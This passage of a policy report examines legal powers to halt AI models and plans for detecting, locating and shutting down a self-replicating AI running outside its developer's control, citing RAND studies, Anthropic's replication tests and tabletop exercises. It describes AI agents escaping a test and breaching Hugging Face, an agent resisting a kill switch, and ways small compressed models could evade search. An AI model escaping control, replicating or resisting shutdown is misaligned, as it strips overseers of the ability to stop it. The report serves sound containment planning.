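| On what finding | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, under the rule cited in June | That a measure is necessary and appropriate; serious and substantiated concern for measures to reduce a risk | No finding legally obliges a company to stop |
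| How fast | Less than 90 minutes in June | No fixed deadline; normally at least ten working days for a response | When the company chooses |
| What appeal | To the head of BIS; the law limits review by the courts | To the EU's courts | None needed, since nobody can give a binding order |
| Does it reach models used only inside a laboratory? | Only use by foreign staff | Largely not | Perhaps, through the company's own controls |
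| Does it reach the state's own use? | Not use by US agencies | Not use solely for military, defence or national security purposes | It gives no power over government use |

Congress could replace the improvised American procedure with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have introduced the Frontier Act. The bill gives officials no powers until it becomes law.

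The dispute in June suggests that such a law would need a standard for deciding when a model's risks are unacceptable. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but someone other than the developer should apply them, because a developer would have an interest in scoring its own model leniently.

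Speed and fairness conflict in an emergency. One solution would be to let officials suspend a model immediately, but have the suspension end after a week or two unless they published their reasons and an independent body or a judge agreed. Under that rule, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on 12 June, but the government would have had to defend its evidence before the end of the month to keep it offline.

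### Models that have not been released

Powers over sales and public access come too late if a model causes harm during testing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A letter like Lutnick's could have barred foreign employees from using it, but American staff could have continued the same tests. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release leaves a similar gap. A power to stop such models would have to apply from training onwards, and officials would need to know that the models existed.

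A government's own use of a model is even harder to restrain, because the officials who could order a halt often work for that government. The June order left American agencies free to keep using Mythos Preview. The decision to stop using Claude in military systems belonged to the Pentagon and the president, and no outside regulator could have made it.

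## Plans for finding and shutting down a system that no one can switch off

An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would do little to stop a model running on computers its developer does not control. No known incident has gone that far, since even the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines. In the harder case, copies of a capable model run undirected on other people's machines, perhaps without the owners' knowledge.

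Responders would have to detect the system, identify it, find its copies, cut off its access to computers and money, get several countries to act together and confirm that it was gone. Various organisations could do parts of this today, but none appears to be responsible for all of it.

### Noticing the system and working out what it is

The first warning would probably come from a victim, an internet provider that saw strange traffic, or a cloud company that found fraudulent accounts. National cybersecurity agencies, such as CISA in the United States, collect such reports. The developer might be among the last to know, because its logs cover only its own computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND's European branch, found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring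 by developers, with little independent checking. Those tests and that monitoring would help little once a model was running elsewhere.

Officials would then need to work out who or what was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that RAND ran four times, in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the imagined crisis, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. A wrong guess could do great harm, because a threat of retaliation might deter a government but would have no effect on software, and retaliating against a country for an accident could start a war.

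The surest way to identify the system would be to get hold of a machine that was running it. Police could do this with a warrant or the owner's permission. Developers could then compare the weights with their own, though a fine-tuned or compressed version would not match exactly. The UK AI Security Institute or CAISI could test the model's capabilities in isolation.

### Finding the copies

Suppose there are 300 stored copies, and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average they would miss three. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding every copy, they would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of finding each one.

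A second, independent search of equal quality would raise the chance of finding everything to about 97 per cent. In practice, as with the search for secret data centres, both searches would tend to fail in the same places, such as a country that would not admit investigators.

A running copy is easier to find than a stored one because it needs much more equipment. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte. That fits on a single disk but exceeds the 640 gigabytes of fast memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, so each running copy needs two such servers. Their 16 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, use about 22 kilowatts, nearly as much as 20 average American homes. Three hundred running copies would need 4,800 chips and 6.7 megawatts. Whoever owns those chips and pays for the electricity would have reason to ask what the chips were doing.

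Since stored copies do no harm until a person or a program loads them, investigators could reasonably concentrate on stopping the running copies, then watch the places where a stored copy could be started. They would have to stop nearly all the running copies quickly. If they missed three, and the number doubled every week, there would be more than 300 after seven weeks.

Smaller and compressed models weaken this advantage. At four bits per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on one server, while a model with 30 billion weights takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits in a good laptop's memory. Nobody could inspect every laptop, and one more busy computer would hardly change a household's electricity bill. The search would therefore work best against the largest models, which are also likely to be the most dangerous.

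### Cutting off computers and money

Cloud companies could, on their own, close the accounts of a system that was renting their servers. The owners of hijacked machines would have to remove the model and patch the flaw that let it in. Many organisations were slow to install patches before the WannaCry attack. An electricity company could cut power to a whole building if investigators knew which one.

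A system that rents its computers also needs money. Assuming a price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, renting 16 chips would cost about $350,000 a year. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could freeze the accounts that paid the bills, and the US Treasury could impose sanctions on anyone who handled the money. These measures would not affect copies on hijacked machines, because the machines' owners would be paying for the electricity.

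Police have some practice at international operations of this kind. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread malicious software. That April they used the servers to remove the program from infected machines, but Emotet was back by November. A model that made its own decisions on each machine would not need control servers, so police could not stop it by seizing them.

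No police force or agency can order a search in every country. The United States and China could warn each other through the incident channel they agreed to in September 2026, but it gives neither country the right to search computers in the other.

### Confirming that it is gone

Cybersecurity agencies and internet companies could keep looking for known signs of the system after the last sighting. Each month without a sighting would make it less likely that a copy was still running and causing trouble, but it would not make stored copies less likely, because they give no sign that they exist. A government could therefore announce that nobody had seen a running copy for some stated period, but it could not honestly announce that the system no longer existed. Even the Pentagon, which was removing Claude from systems it controlled, gave outsiders no way to check that the removal was complete.

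### Could a loose model keep itself running?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. According to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, he meant a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

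Such a system could last only if each running copy, on average, starts at least one new copy before somebody removes it, just as a disease keeps spreading only if each case causes at least one more. If every 100 copies start 90 successors, a population of 100 falls to about 12 after 20 rounds. If they start 110, it grows to more than 670.

Sceptics argue that large models would fall well below that threshold. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a specialist named Watkins says that copying a full language model is not like copying a small computer worm, and that nothing as powerful as Mythos could currently copy itself because of the resources required. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also produce a lot of suspicious traffic. O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*,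 expects defenders would almost certainly catch a large model before it got out of control.

This argument is strong for frontier models. A one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and the copy is useless unless two powerful servers are available at the other end to run it. The argument is much weaker for small models, because the same connection can send a 15-gigabyte model in 20 minutes.

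Anthropic tested small models and published its results on 12 October. In one test, described in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, the company ran a Google model with 26 billion weights across 15 cheap Android television boxes. At four bits per weight, each box would have to hold less than a gigabyte of the weights. A model of that size can therefore run, at least slowly, without a data centre.

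Running on cheap devices is easier than spreading between them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it, as did GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July breach. But Anthropic had simplified these tests by removing some security steps. GLM-5.2 is also far larger than the models that struggled, so the tests did not show a model that was both small enough to run on cheap devices and able to spread reliably.

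Anthropic expects small models to close that gap, and calculated that they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This estimate is an extrapolation from simplified tests that left out defences found on real networks. The company also expects the first such systems to spread slowly, which would give defenders more time.

In the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and he saw some "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have an interest in the debate, because warnings about powerful AI also advertise what AI can do. But it tested models that other companies had published, so independent researchers can try to repeat the work. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist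 at the University of Colorado Denver, found the results worrying even though they came from controlled conditions, because a worm that can improvise might get into devices its makers had never planned for. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considered Anthropic's post more of a hypothetical than a prediction, and said nobody yet knew how likely the scenario was.

The sceptics are probably right that a frontier model could not survive for long on stolen computers today. They have not shown the same for small models, which can already do parts of the process and are improving quickly. A small model that spread by itself might do about as much damage as a bad computer worm such as WannaCry, which would be serious but far from the takeover that Amodei described.

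Watkins worries more about human attackers than about AI roaming the internet by itself. A person could supply the hardware and money that a loose model lacked, and could restart it after every shutdown. The sceptics' argument about resources does not rule out this threat.

### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers a far worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He chose three: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and software that fights the AI. The table lists the two kinds of software separately.

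| Option | Expected effect on the AI | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage to the electronics and power supplies it needs | Widespread loss of electricity, communications and computers; possible nuclear retaliation | Uncertain to work and probably not viable |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate easily | Severe harm to finance, public safety, industry and other essential services | Very hard to achieve, and would contain the AI without removing it |
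| Software that uses up computing power | Less capacity for the AI | Less than from the measures above, but the software might be hard to remove afterwards | Highly speculative |
| AI that hunts down and deletes copies | Removal from infected machines | Less than from the measures above, but the hunter might itself escape control | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the devices attached to them. Buildings give some protection. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The United States would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions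 to cover its own mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these explosions for the start of a war. The pulse might also do more harm to people than to the AI, because people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer argues that if officials knew where the AI was running, they could do better by cutting the power to those data centres.

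He examined three ways of shutting down the internet. One is to disrupt the system that routes traffic between networks. To do this, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

Another method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 central servers, so Vermeer considers this the more feasible method. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when copies of the directory saved elsewhere expired. But losing the names might hardly hinder a capable AI, because they exist for people's convenience.

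The last option is to disconnect the internet's physical links. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Shutting down the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Any shutdown would also make the AI harder to remove, since people could not use the internet to share patches or coordinate their work.

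Using AI against AI would do less damage. The AI doing the search could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could steal. Clark (2026) similarly suggests in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which might sell such agents.

The hunter would have to break into other people's machines and adapt to an opponent, and Vermeer doubts that anyone could build one capable enough to win and still keep it under control. OpenAI's failure in July to keep its agents inside a test environment strengthens this objection. Breaking into computers without the owners' consent would also be illegal in many countries, even to remove the rogue system.

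Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so prevention is essential and governments should plan together before a crisis. His pessimism applies to sudden, worldwide action by one country. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting off power, which would be the natural response to a system that investigators caught early. He expects governments could take these measures quickly in many places if they agreed on them beforehand.

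### Who has a plan

Planning for such an emergency has barely begun. Somani and colleagues found that governments had no shared definition of loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend that developers set rules for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly, and that governments track computing resources and consider making incident reporting compulsory.

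Other researchers have tried to supply the missing thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in use. The July breach is hard to place on this scale because it began in a test and ended in another company's live systems. Officials using the scale might have argued over the level while the agents were still active.

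Something similar happened in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played ministers while criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. In the second part, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the government could no longer solve the problem by pressing one company. That is close to the problem of a loose system, except that people were still directing the attacks.

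The American exercises have also focused on human attackers or on cyber incidents in general. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, was a four-hour session on sharing information and coordinating with companies, according to SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison 2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026, in which an enemy used AI to attack faster than people could respond. Better defences against such an enemy would also help against a rogue system. But an enemy has leaders who can order a halt, so the exercise did not cover how to end an attack that nobody controls.

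Many participants in RAND's game about rogue agents said current capabilities would be inadequate, and an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed. They wanted faster analysis of attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. Because the game started with agents that had already spread around the world, it is better evidence of the need to act early than of the odds of containing a smaller outbreak.

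China has gone further in its written plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Officials must therefore monitor for AI emergencies and try to prevent them, but the listing does not by itself give them a way to find or stop a loose model.

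*AI companies plot "the day after"* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately preparing for the public and political reaction to a disaster, most likely a large cyberattack. OpenAI said it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might rush to pass laws after a disaster. The companies may also have technical containment plans that they do not discuss publicly.

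A proposal to require a kill switch for advanced AI has support in both American parties. If it worked, the switch would be useful on a developer's own machines, but Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that paused its tests after a kill switch failed to stop an agent. A switch would also be little help against copies on other people's computers, and experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off every AI system.

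In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had not announced any compulsory reporting. The law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December. Without it, companies might hesitate to report scattered signs that could reveal a system outside official control while only a few copies existed.
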